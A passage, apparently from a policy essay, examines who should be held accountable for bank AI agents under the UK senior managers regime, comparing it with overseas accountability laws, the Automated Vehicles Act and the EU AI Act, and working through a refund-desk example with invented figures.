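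Regulators could reduce that incentive by asking for evidence of results, such as how many wrong refunds get through, and giving little credit for approval alone. Mills moves partly in this direction, recommending that the FCA consider clarifying how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, and that it expect testing that continues after launch and controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds.

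Mills did not propose replacing the regime. None of the firms that responded had argued for changing its accountability model, but they wanted to know how to apply it. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) notes that this means there will be no new AI rulebook. It also reports a warning by Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England that regulators must keep asking whether rules written without AI in mind are still sufficient.

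### The FCA's guidance of October and November 2026

The FCA had promised more guidance after the Treasury Committee's report. On 19 October it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a web page of good and poor practice, and updated it on 1 December. The examples come from its supervision of firms, its contact with industry and its AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the page's three main subjects: duties to consumers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience.

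The FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to Wraight (2026) in *Data Quality for AI Governance*. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports failings at more than 200 firms, and lawyers told the publication that they expected tougher supervision and enforcement. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and have evidence ready that they meet its expectations.

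A second page, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. These obligations apply whether the firm built the system or bought it from a supplier, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress.

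The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. If a customer's agent claimed a refund, the bank would need a way to recognise that it was dealing with an agent and to check what the customer had authorised. Someone at the bank would also have to be responsible for that check.

David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's findings on good practice did little to clarify what it expects. He was writing on 18 November, before the page on agents appeared and the FCA updated its examples. The later expectations in Albu's account would not fully answer his complaint. They make it clear that a chief operating officer must understand the refund agent's risks and controls, but they don't specify how many cases to test, what error rate is acceptable or how much time a reviewer needs.

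The FCA has good reasons to avoid precise numbers. A reasonable error rate for £10 refunds would be far too high for mortgage decisions, and a detailed checklist could encourage managers to complete it without thinking about the risk. It would also date quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. The regulator could still help managers and reviewers by publishing worked cases, without setting a universal standard. It could say, for instance, whether a senior manager who relied on a 99.8% approval rate without ever testing the reviewers had taken reasonable steps.

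### When a supplier changes the model

Many banks will build agents on a model that another company supplies and can change overnight without notice, so it may seem unfair to hold a senior manager accountable for the model. Addleshaw Goddard accepts part of this objection, because a detailed investigation of a proprietary "black box" tool may not be realistic. Traditional model risk management also fits poorly. Mills explains that checking a model once before launch is not enough when models update continuously and draw on inputs the firm did not create.

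The FCA still holds the firm and its senior managers responsible. Slaughter and May highlights a passage in which Mills states that individuals remain accountable for outcomes even where changes to a model are outside their direct control. Taken literally, that is harsher than the duty of responsibility, under which a senior manager is liable only if they failed to take reasonable steps.

A better reply to the objection is that the owner answers for things they can control: the decision to deploy the agent, the limits on what it can do, the tests and the monitoring. Suppose the supplier updates the model on Tuesday night and the agent starts misreading dates, so it refuses 5% of valid claims. If the bank runs 200 old, valid claims through the agent every morning, it should see about ten wrong refusals on Wednesday and can switch the agent off. If it has no such test, the owner has to explain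 why not. The bank could also negotiate a contract that requires notice of changes or lets the bank stay on a fixed version for a time.

This reply doesn't cover every case. If the update caused only one wrong refusal in every 1,000 valid claims, a set of 200 test claims would have about an 18% chance of including an affected claim. Running the same claims again the next day would not improve those odds, and the bank might refuse dozens of customers before anyone spotted the pattern. If the owner had taken all reasonable precautions, no senior manager would be guilty of misconduct, although the bank might still have to compensate the customers. The same can happen when a well-supervised employee makes a mistake.

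A small firm may lack the bargaining power to get notice of changes, but its senior manager can still restrict the agent to tasks where mistakes would do little harm, or decide not to use it. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator has warned firms about depending too much on their suppliers. If many banks rely on the same supplier, one failure could affect all of them at once, and no single owner could prevent that. The Critical Third Parties regime is meant for such risks, but Mills stresses that it adds to firms' own responsibilities rather than replacing them.

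### A worked example for the refund desk

The following allocation is an illustration with invented figures. Neither regulator has approved it. The bank makes the chief operating officer the named owner and writes the responsibility like this:

> The chief operating officer is responsible for the retail refund agent, including the decision to deploy it, its permissions and limits, its testing and monitoring, and the staffing and design of human review. This responsibility covers any model or service a supplier provides for the agent. The chief operating officer may suspend the agent at any time without further approval.

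The last sentence gives the owner power to match the responsibility. A bank with hundreds of agents could not sensibly describe each one in a Statement of Responsibilities, but it could refer to "automated refunds" in the Statement and keep the full wording in an internal register. Addleshaw Goddard suggests that firms also consider where AI appears in their responsibilities maps.

Other people would still have duties. The head of retail operations would run the desk day to day and report problems to the owner. The chief risk officer would check independently that the limits and monitoring were adequate. The person responsible for model risk would make sure someone outside the project had validated the agent.

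The owner could take these steps and keep these records to show reasonable care:

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Before launch, run the agent on 2,000 past claims with known answers, including duplicates and claims from vulnerable customers. | Error rates for each type of claim, the rate the owner accepted and the reasons |
| Cap each refund at £200 and automatically block a second payment for the same transaction. | The current settings and a log of who changed them |
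| Measure how long a proper review takes before setting staffing levels and targets. | The timings and the staffing decision based on them |
| Plant test claims with known errors among the real ones. | The share that reviewers caught each month and what the owner did about it |
| Repeat a smaller set of tests every day and after any change the supplier announces. | The model version, if known, and the test results |
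| Have someone outside the desk check a weekly sample of paid and refused claims. | Errors found, related complaints and corrections |
| Set an error rate at which staff must suspend the agent, and rehearse processing refunds by hand. | The threshold, the rehearsal results and any suspensions |

These steps apply Addleshaw Goddard's general advice to set guard rails on the approval and performance of AI tools and to respond rapidly to problems. The FCA also expects controls to work in real time and under stress. Records protect the owner only if the owner acts on them. If the monthly figures showed that reviewers caught 30% of the planted errors and the chief operating officer did nothing for six months, those figures would be strong evidence against the officer.

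The reviewer is still responsible for their own conduct. They must open each claim, apply the refund policy honestly to the information on the screen, reject or escalate anything that looks wrong, and tell a manager if they do not have enough time to do this. They are not responsible for information that the screen leaves out, the agent's limits or the number of staff. Once a reviewer has reported that two minutes is too short, the head of retail operations has to deal with the problem or take it to the owner.

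Under this allocation, the owner would be responsible for the 400 duplicate refunds if the screen hid earlier payments and the bank had not installed the automatic block. The case against the reviewer would be stronger if the screen had shown a clear warning each time and the reviewer had clicked through all 400 without reading them. The owner would still have to explain why the weekly checks missed the duplicates. The manager who set the reviewer's targets should not decide any discipline.

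## How other laws hold named people or firms responsible

The SMCR holds senior managers to a test of reasonable steps and leaves junior staff liable for their own conduct. Other laws differ in whom they name, what that person or firm is responsible for, what the authorities must prove, what the penalty is, and how they treat the frontline worker. Only the last two laws in the table deal specifically with automated systems.

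| Law | Whom it names | Responsible for | What the authorities must prove | Main sanctions | Frontline worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Financial Accountability Regime | Directors and most senior executives of banks, insurers and pension funds | Running their area with care and preventing serious breaches | Lack of honesty or care, or a failure to take reasonable steps | Loss of deferred pay, disqualification | Outside the regime |
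| Ireland: Senior Executive Accountability Regime | Senior executives and directors | Avoiding breaches in their area | A failure to take reasonable steps | Fines of up to €1 million, disqualification | Separate conduct standards bind some staff |
| Singapore: accountability guidelines | Senior managers of core functions | Their area and the actions of their staff | No set test, since the guidelines create no offence | A worse supervisory assessment of the firm | The firm sets standards for all employees |
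| US: Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and finance chief | The company's periodic financial reports | The signer knew that the report fell short | Up to 20 years in prison | No special protection |
| US: responsible corporate officer doctrine | Anyone with enough authority over the problem | Preventing and correcting violations, mainly in food and drugs | Authority to prevent or correct the violation, and a failure to do so | Up to a year in prison for a first food or drug offence | Hard to convict without authority |
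| UK: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorised company and a nominated individual | The company for safe driving, the individual for safety information | For the individual, an information offence by the company. The individual must then prove due diligence. | Loss of authorisation, or up to five years in prison for information offences | Immunity from many driving offences |
| EU: AI Act | The organisation using the system, which assigns people to oversee it | Proper use and oversight of high-risk AI | A breach by the organisation | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No penalty in the Act for poor oversight, but other laws apply |

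### Reasonable steps in Australia and Ireland

Australia's regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025, according to Guerdon Associates' *Parliament passes FAR Act with expected remuneration provisions*. Like UK senior managers, Australian executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law. *FAR Lessons from UK Enforcement* (2025), from the pension funds' trade association ASFA, lists a further duty to prevent matters that would damage the firm's prudential standing or reputation. An executive could breach that duty even if the firm had broken no rule, whereas the UK's duty of responsibility always requires a breach by the firm. The 400 duplicate refunds would be far too small to trigger the Australian duty, but an agent that paid out enough to threaten the bank's finances could trigger it.

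The most distinctive sanction is the loss of deferred pay. Firms must hold back 40% of an executive's variable pay (mostly bonuses) for at least four years, with an exemption for small amounts. If a chief operating officer earned a bonus of A$400,000, the bank would hold back A$160,000. If it emerged in the third year that the officer had ignored evidence of the refund agent rejecting valid claims, the bank would have to cut the deferred bonus in proportion to the failure and notify the regulator. It would also have to ensure that the officer did not receive the lost amount in some other way, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

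Deferral suits AI agents because their errors can take years to come to light. But the employer decides first, and a bank may hesitate to fault its own executive if doing so would help a case against the bank.

Two regulators run the Australian regime, ASIC for conduct and APRA for financial soundness. They can disqualify an executive from the industry, and their draft revised guidance, *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), also lists directions and court-enforceable undertakings. Fining an individual is harder because carelessness alone would not be enough. Stephen Jones, then the financial services minister, described civil penalties for individuals who assist in the organisation's breach (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2023). The few criminal offences mostly concern obstruction. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives the example of a senior employee who fails to take reasonable steps to make the firm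 obey a regulator's direction.

The regime has no conduct code for ordinary staff. ASIC and APRA could not use the regime against a refund reviewer, although the bank could still dismiss the reviewer.

Ireland's regime is closer to the UK's. McCann FitzGerald's *The Individual Accountability Framework and SEAR* (2026) describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop the firm from committing or continuing certain breaches in the executive's area. The duty has applied to executives since July 2024 and to non-executive directors since July 2025. Separate conduct standards cover people in designated "controlled functions", some of them junior, so a reviewer's exposure would depend on their job.

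The Central Bank of Ireland used to have to establish wrongdoing by a firm before it could act against the managers who took part. *Individual Accountability*, on legalblog.ie, explains that the new law breaks this "participation link". If a bank fought its own case for years, the regulator could pursue the chief operating officer in the meantime.

Irish firms also have to document more than who is responsible for what. Institute of Directors Ireland's *The Central Bank of Ireland's Individual Accountability Framework* mentions records of the reasonable steps executives took and tables showing how they delegated their work. Those records would help an investigator find out who approved assigning two people to review 100,000 refunds.

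### Singapore leaves more to the firm

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) chose to issue guidelines rather than create a new statutory duty. The guidelines took effect on 10 September 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Singapore regulator to hold senior managers in FIs to account*, and set five outcomes for firms to work towards. The law firm Clifford Chance (2020) groups these outcomes under the accountability of senior managers, the oversight of staff whose work carries material risk, and the conduct of all employees.

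Under guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), firms should hold senior managers responsible for the actions of their employees as well as for the business they run. MAS left enforcement largely to firms. Its 2018 proposal, republished by Mondo Visione, made each firm ultimately responsible for holding its managers accountable. Breaking the guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take a breach into account when it assesses the firm, and it has separate powers to ban unfit people from the industry.

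MAS took a similar approach to AI in November 2025, when it consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk, including the risks of AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee how their firms manage AI risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relied on it. IMDA's 2026 framework for AI agents, which covers all industries, is voluntary too and attaches no penalty to any of the roles it describes.

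This flexibility lets a small firm adopt simpler controls than a large bank. But a refund reviewer's protection would depend on whether the bank chose to hold the chief operating officer responsible, and that officer might have a say in the choice.

### Knowledge or authority in US law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in writing that each periodic report containing financial statements fully complies with securities law (vLex, *18 U.S.C. § 1350*). Someone who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is also wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 1350*).

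An executive who signs a false report without knowing it is false does not commit this offence, even if they were careless in not knowing. A separate provision partly addresses this by requiring the same two officers to state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Many chief executives also ask subordinates to sign internal certificates first, so certification tends to spread to more junior staff. If a bank's chief operating officer had to certify the refund agent, the reviewers might soon have to certify their own approvals.

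By contrast, the responsible corporate officer doctrine does not require proof that an officer knew of the violation. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in late 1971, and in March 1972 they still found contaminated food there, despite some improvement. Acme pleaded guilty. Park argued that sanitation was the job of dependable subordinates, who were already dealing with the problem. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each.

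An appeal court overturned the conviction, but the Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew about the rodents in Baltimore. The 1970 letter was still important evidence because largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities, so Park had reason to doubt them.

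An executive can argue in defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation. If they produce some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they could have prevented it. The majority was willing to assume that nobody could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, but did not accept that this excused basic failures in 16 warehouses. Justice Stewart, dissenting, agreed with a test based on negligence but objected that the trial judge had in effect told jurors to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty.

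The doctrine applies mainly to laws protecting public health and safety, so it would not cover a bank's refunds. A similar rule for AI agents would make it much harder for a chief operating officer to use ignorance or delegation as a defense, especially after a warning about another agent run by the same team. It would not automatically exempt junior staff, since the Court refused to limit liability to a single employee. But a reviewer could hardly be guilty of failing to fix a screen that only managers could change.

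### The driver's immunity in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the person closest to the machine much stronger protection than any of the financial regimes. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. The government must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

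While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who could take control but is not doing so. That person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended this immunity after a three-year review. Their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), cites people's difficulty with passive monitoring and concludes that users should not be accountable for failing to notice problems. The commissions also rejected suggestions that users should have to react to a burst tyre or an emergency siren, because a person who has been free to look away may not respond in time.

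The user does have to respond to a "transition demand", a signal to take control by the end of a set period. The Act requires the government to make rules, as far as reasonably practicable, so that:

- any person who may legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the signal, including people with disabilities
- the user has enough time to prepare and take over
- the vehicle keeps driving safely in the meantime
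- the vehicle deals safely with a user who does not respond.

The Law Commissions reported that 10 seconds might be enough for the user to take over, but the time needed depended on many factors. If the user doesn't respond before the handover period ends, they normally lose their immunity for anything the vehicle does afterwards, but they keep it if the offence results from the vehicle failing to deal safely with the missed handover.

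The user keeps some protection after taking over. In the Law Commissions' example, a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the user takes control too late to avoid a collision. The user commits no offence if their own driving met the standard of a careful and competent driver in that situation.

Users remain responsible for things they can reasonably control, such as insurance, children's seat belts, tolls and parking. They lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the vehicle to use the feature where it is not authorised. It is also a new offence to use a vehicle in a state that a competent and careful user would obviously see as dangerous. A person who relies on the immunity generally has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and had not let a transition period run out, so the case could depend on the vehicle's records.

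A bank could apply the same idea to refunds. The agent would hold back doubtful cases, show the reviewer why, allow ten minutes for each and make no payment without an answer. Reviewers would be responsible only for their decisions on those cases, not for refunds the agent paid by itself. But the driver has immunity only if the government has first found that the vehicle is safe without a monitor. Nobody makes that finding for refund agents, so a bank that stopped blaming reviewers would still need evidence that the agent could work safely without them.

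### The company and its named individuals

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or developer, with general responsibility for keeping it up to the self-driving standard. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Law Commissions wanted regulators to learn from such incidents rather than copy the criminal penalties for human drivers. Injured people would claim from the vehicle's insurer without having to prove fault.

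Companies are criminally liable mainly for giving the regulator false or misleading safety information or withholding information they have to provide. A company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. Individuals convicted of this offence face up to five years in prison, or up to 14 years if the offence hid a heightened risk of a dangerous incident and someone then died or was seriously injured in such an incident.

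The government may require the company to nominate an individual, with their consent, to be responsible for the information. If the company commits an information offence, the nominated individual is guilty too unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Parliament dropped a similar reversal of the burden of proof for bankers before the SMCR's duty took effect. The Law Commissions supported the reversal here because the nominee knows far more than a prosecutor about how the company prepared its safety case.

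Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it, which means knowing about it or deliberately ignoring it. The Law Commissions had first suggested making them liable for neglect as well. Developers replied that this could punish directors who had little to do with safety, while missing the engineer who understood the risks best.

The nominated individual's role is therefore much narrower than that of the refund agent's named owner. The nominee is responsible for giving truthful information about the vehicle, not for how well it drives. An equivalent nominee at the bank could truthfully report that reviewers had two minutes per refund, but would have no duty to give them more time.

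When a vehicle has nobody in the driving seat, a licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems, usually through staff in a remote control room. The Law Commissions warned of boredom, inattention and information overload among these staff, and wanted operators to show how they would combat these problems before receiving a licence. Remote staff are in much the same position as refund reviewers, but the statutory immunity does not protect them because it covers only a person in the vehicle.

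Most of this is not yet in force, including the driver's immunity, the company's duties and the information offences, according to the official text as updated to 12 June 2026. Rules on tampering and unsuitable parts took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the permit scheme for self-driving passenger services followed on 15 May. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) says that marketing restrictions will start on 7 January 2027 and that consultation on the safety principles ran until 9 September 2026. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. Until the immunity begins, people in the driving seat remain subject to ordinary driving law.

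### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses the same weakness in human monitoring by trying to make the monitors more effective. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

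Neither article applies to every AI agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not ordinary refunds, so the refund desk would probably fall outside it. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

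Article 26 of the AI Act places its duties on the deployer, which also faces the fines, and does not make the assigned overseer liable. An employee who oversees a system for a bank is not normally a deployer, though a sole trader who uses a high-risk system for work could be. Overseers could still face claims or penalties under national law, professional rules or their employment contracts, and the AI Act gives them no immunity comparable to the driver's.

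Article 26's requirements could help an overseer who is blamed for an error. A loan officer with two minutes per application and no power to reject the system's advice could argue that the bank had failed to provide the authority and support the article requires. But the bank would also have a record naming that officer as the person who was supposed to catch the error.

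## What theory predicts about fairness and care

It usually seems unfair to blame people for something they could not control or could not have known about. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists intention, foreseeability and control as the traditional conditions for moral and legal culpability. Nobody on the refund desk intends to pay the wrong customer, so the dispute there is about carelessness, and foreseeability and control matter most.

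The reviewer at the bank sees each refund but has little control over anything else. The chief operating officer controls the whole arrangement without ever seeing a refund. Supporters of named ownership therefore have to show that an executive can deserve blame for an action they never saw. They also have the harder task of showing that blaming the executive is a reason to treat the reviewer more leniently.

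### Many people contribute to one wrong refund

Suppose the agent pays a customer twice. An AI company trained the model, a product manager left earlier payments off the screen, an executive approved a review team of two, a line manager set the daily target, and a reviewer clicked "approve". Each can truthfully say that the loss would not have happened without the others.

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected two common answers because he thought they distort the idea of responsibility. Hierarchical responsibility blames whoever is highest in the chain of command, and collective responsibility blames the organisation or everyone in it. Thompson argued for judging each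 official personally, by asking whether that person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily. An official can offer an excuse on either point, for example that the harm would have happened anyway, or that they did not know.

Named ownership could easily become the hierarchical responsibility that Thompson rejected. A regulator that punished the person named on the register each time an agent made a mistake would be punishing them for their position rather than their conduct. The UK's duty of responsibility mostly avoids this objection because the regulator must prove that the senior manager failed to take reasonable steps. The Mills Review's stricter position on model changes is harder to defend, unless "accountable" means only that individuals must explain what happened.

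### Whether an executive can answer for a refund they never saw

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, distinguished four meanings of "responsible", using a ship's captain as an example. Role responsibility comes with a job, so the captain is responsible for the passengers' safety even while asleep. Causal responsibility means bringing something about, as a storm does when it sinks the ship. Capacity responsibility means being able to understand and control one's own conduct. Liability responsibility means that it is right to punish someone or make them pay.

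The chief operating officer takes on role responsibility for the refund agent when the bank makes it part of the officer's job. From then on, it is fair to ask the officer to explain a wrong refund, whether or not they saw it. Punishing the officer fairly requires more than role responsibility, because a failure can happen even when the person in charge has done their job properly.

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on blame and too little on the basic ability to explain oneself. A person can explain an action by justifying it or by excusing it. The officer might justify having two reviewers by showing that tests had found very few errors. If the tests were wrong, the officer might instead excuse the decision by admitting that two reviewers were too few but arguing that there had been good reason to trust the tests.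 An officer who never asked for tests would struggle to justify or excuse the decision.

"I never saw it" is therefore a weak excuse if looking was part of the job. *Responsibility without Consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) opens with a passage in which Hart defends blaming people for failing to stop and think about a danger, unless they were incapable of doing so. The officer could not have predicted which refunds would be wrong, but could have estimated how many. If 500 of the 100,000 refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of them, the bank will pay about 350 wrong refunds a year, and an executive who accepts that arrangement has made a decision about all of them.

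The argument is weaker when the executive could not have discovered the risk. The executive might have tested the agent thoroughly and still missed a fault that a supplier introduced overnight. Some people would hold the executive responsible anyway, because senior managers choose well-paid jobs and know the terms. That might justify taking away a bonus or expecting the executive to resign, since people can agree in advance to bear the consequences of bad luck. But a public finding of misconduct would mean that the executive behaved badly, and agreeing to the terms of the job does not justify that.

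Luck also causes unfairness between executives. Two banks could run identical refund desks, and only one might make an error that ruins a vulnerable customer. Both executives took the same risk, but a regulator is far more likely to investigate the one whose customer suffered. Regulators could reduce this unfairness by inspecting refund desks before anything goes wrong.

### Four gaps in responsibility

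The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that nobody can properly predict or control a machine that keeps learning, so nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are at least four responsibility gaps in AI, rather than the single one people often talk about, and that some of them existed in large organisations long before AI. The refund examples in the table are illustrations.

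| Gap | What is missing | Example | What a named owner would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A supplier's update causes errors that nobody at the bank could have foreseen | Very little, if the owner took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | A reviewer cannot tell a customer why the agent refused a claim | The owner can explain why the bank uses the agent, but perhaps not why it refused this claim |
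| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain decisions to citizens | A tax office uses a similar agent, and its contractor will not reveal how it works | Citizens know whom to question, but the owner still needs information from the contractor |
| Active responsibility | People with the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | The product team thinks only about making refunds faster | One person has a clear duty to prevent harm before it happens |

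Named ownership looks most useful for active responsibility, because it gives someone a duty before anything goes wrong. But the owner also needs enough training to understand the agent and enough power to change it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that a new legal rule alone can close these gaps. They would design the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to human reasons and fit human abilities. On the refund desk, that would mean changing the screen and the workload as well as naming an owner in the register.

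Scholars disagree about whether a culpability gap is a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if developers made the risk as low as was technically feasible and protected each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they reply that engineers know what reasonable care looks like for a bridge, while people still disagree about what it looks like for AI.

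*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the present concept defective and proposing to split it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This split is useful on the refund desk because problems of knowledge and problems of control need different remedies. Better records would help if nobody knows who approved the staffing, but if the person who answers for the staffing cannot change it, only giving them the power to do so would help.

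An unfilled culpability gap can also harm the reviewer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's concern that people who cannot find anyone who deserves blame may look for a scapegoat. A reviewer can end up in the moral crumple zone this way.

### Blaming the owner does not clear the reviewer

Two people can both be fully to blame for the same loss, just as two burglars who rob a house together are each guilty of the whole burglary. Blaming the owner therefore needn't reduce the reviewer's blame. Compensation is different because the total is fixed. If a customer loses £2,000 and the bank pays it all back, the reviewer has nothing left to pay.

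There are four possibilities on the refund desk:

- The owner is at fault if the screen hid earlier payments and the owner had ignored complaints about it.
- The reviewer is at fault if they had plenty of time and a clear warning but approved a false claim for a friend.
- Both are at fault if the reviewer clicked through hundreds of warnings without reading them and the owner ignored monthly reports showing this.
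- Neither is at fault if a rare error got past careful tests and a careful reviewer.

Even if it is fair to punish the owner, it may also be fair to punish the reviewer. The reviewer's best defence is that they lacked the time or information to catch the error. Whether the bank has a named owner doesn't affect the strength of that defence, and it is a bad defence either way if the reviewer was dishonest.

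A named owner could still help the reviewer, because investigating the owner would produce the evidence about staffing and targets that an overworked reviewer needs for their defense. But the owner also has a reason to blame the reviewer, and moral theory cannot predict which effect will be stronger.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Fairness concerns what people deserve for what they have done, whereas the economics of liability concerns how liability affects what they do next. It suggests putting liability on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Threatening people with liability for a risk they can do little about worries them but does little to reduce the risk.

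Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, use a standard model of this idea. If someone spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)* and the harm is *h*, then the expected cost to society from care and accidents is:

*x + p(x)h*

Society does best if people keep spending on care until another £1 would prevent less than £1 of expected harm. Someone who pays for all the care but bears only a share *s* of the harm will stop too early, because they will minimise *x + s × p(x)h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of harm and *h* is the size of the harm.

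The refund desk shows how much this can matter. Every figure in this example is invented. The agent proposes 100,000 refunds a year, of which 0.5%, or 500, are wrong. Each wrong refund that gets through costs £2,000, including the payment itself, the investigation and any harm to customers. A reviewer costs £50,000 a year. The bank has three options:

- **Option A:** Keep two reviewers, who catch 30% of the errors.
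- **Option B:** Hire six more. Each of the eight reviewers then has nearly eight minutes per refund, and together they catch 70%.
- **Option C:** Keep two reviewers but spend £150,000 on tighter limits and better testing. The error rate falls to 0.1%, and the reviewers catch 60% of the remaining errors because the system highlights doubtful refunds.

| Option | Cost of controls and reviewers | Wrong refunds proposed | Wrong refunds missed | Cost of missed errors | Total cost |
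|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100,000 | 500 | 350 | £700,000 | £800,000 |
| B | £400,000 | 500 | 150 | £300,000 | £700,000 |
| C | £250,000 | 100 | 40 | £80,000 | £330,000 |

Hiring six more reviewers is worthwhile, but preventing the errors is much better. Even if the reviewers still caught only 30% of errors, option C would beat option A as long as the limits and testing cut the error rate below about 0.39%.

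If the bank threatened the two reviewers under option A with dismissal and their catch rate rose from 30% to 35%, they would catch 25 more errors and save £50,000. To match option C, they would have to catch 77% of errors with less than two minutes per refund. The threat could also make them reject valid refunds to be safe. If each wrongful rejection cost £100, rejecting 0.5% of the valid refunds would cancel almost the whole saving.

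Punishing reviewers for dishonesty, such as approving a friend's false claim, still makes economic sense because they can avoid it at no cost to the bank. The owner is better placed to deal with errors that come from the agent's limits, the screen or the workload.

Nor will the owner necessarily choose option C. Suppose the owner's budget pays for reviewers and controls, but the owner feels only part of the cost of errors because the rest falls on customers or other departments. If that share is *s*, the options cost the owner:

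- Option A: £100,000 + £700,000*s*
- Option C: £250,000 + £80,000*s*

Option C costs £150,000 more to run but avoids £620,000 of losses, so the owner prefers it once *s* exceeds 150,000 ÷ 620,000, or about 24%. If option C were unavailable, the owner would have to bear more than 75% of the losses before preferring option B to option A. Making an owner liable for a modest share of the harm could therefore be enough to get better testing, but not more staff.

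### How large the penalty has to be

In practice, a senior manager rarely pays a percentage of the losses. They face a small chance of a large personal penalty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the owner loses 2% of any extra spending from their bonus. Option C costs £150,000 more than option A, so choosing it costs the owner £3,000. Under option A the owner has a 5% chance of punishment, and under option C the chance is zero. An owner who cares only about the average financial result will choose option C if:

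5% × penalty > £3,000

The penalty must therefore be more than £60,000. For an officer who earned £200,000 during the breach, that is 30% of their pay, within the FCA's usual starting range for fines on individuals.

The result depends heavily on the chance of punishment. If that chance were 1% instead of 5%, the penalty would have to exceed £300,000, which only a very large fine or an industry ban could match. The result also depends on how much the owner believes the spending reduces that chance. If option C reduced it from 5% to only 2%, the penalty would have to exceed £100,000. Clear guidance on reasonable steps could therefore partly replace a higher fine, by assuring owners that good controls will protect them.

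Most people dislike large risks, so a real executive might choose option C at a lower penalty. But an executive who expects to change jobs before anyone discovers the errors might ignore a higher one.

### A penalty can exceed what the owner can pay

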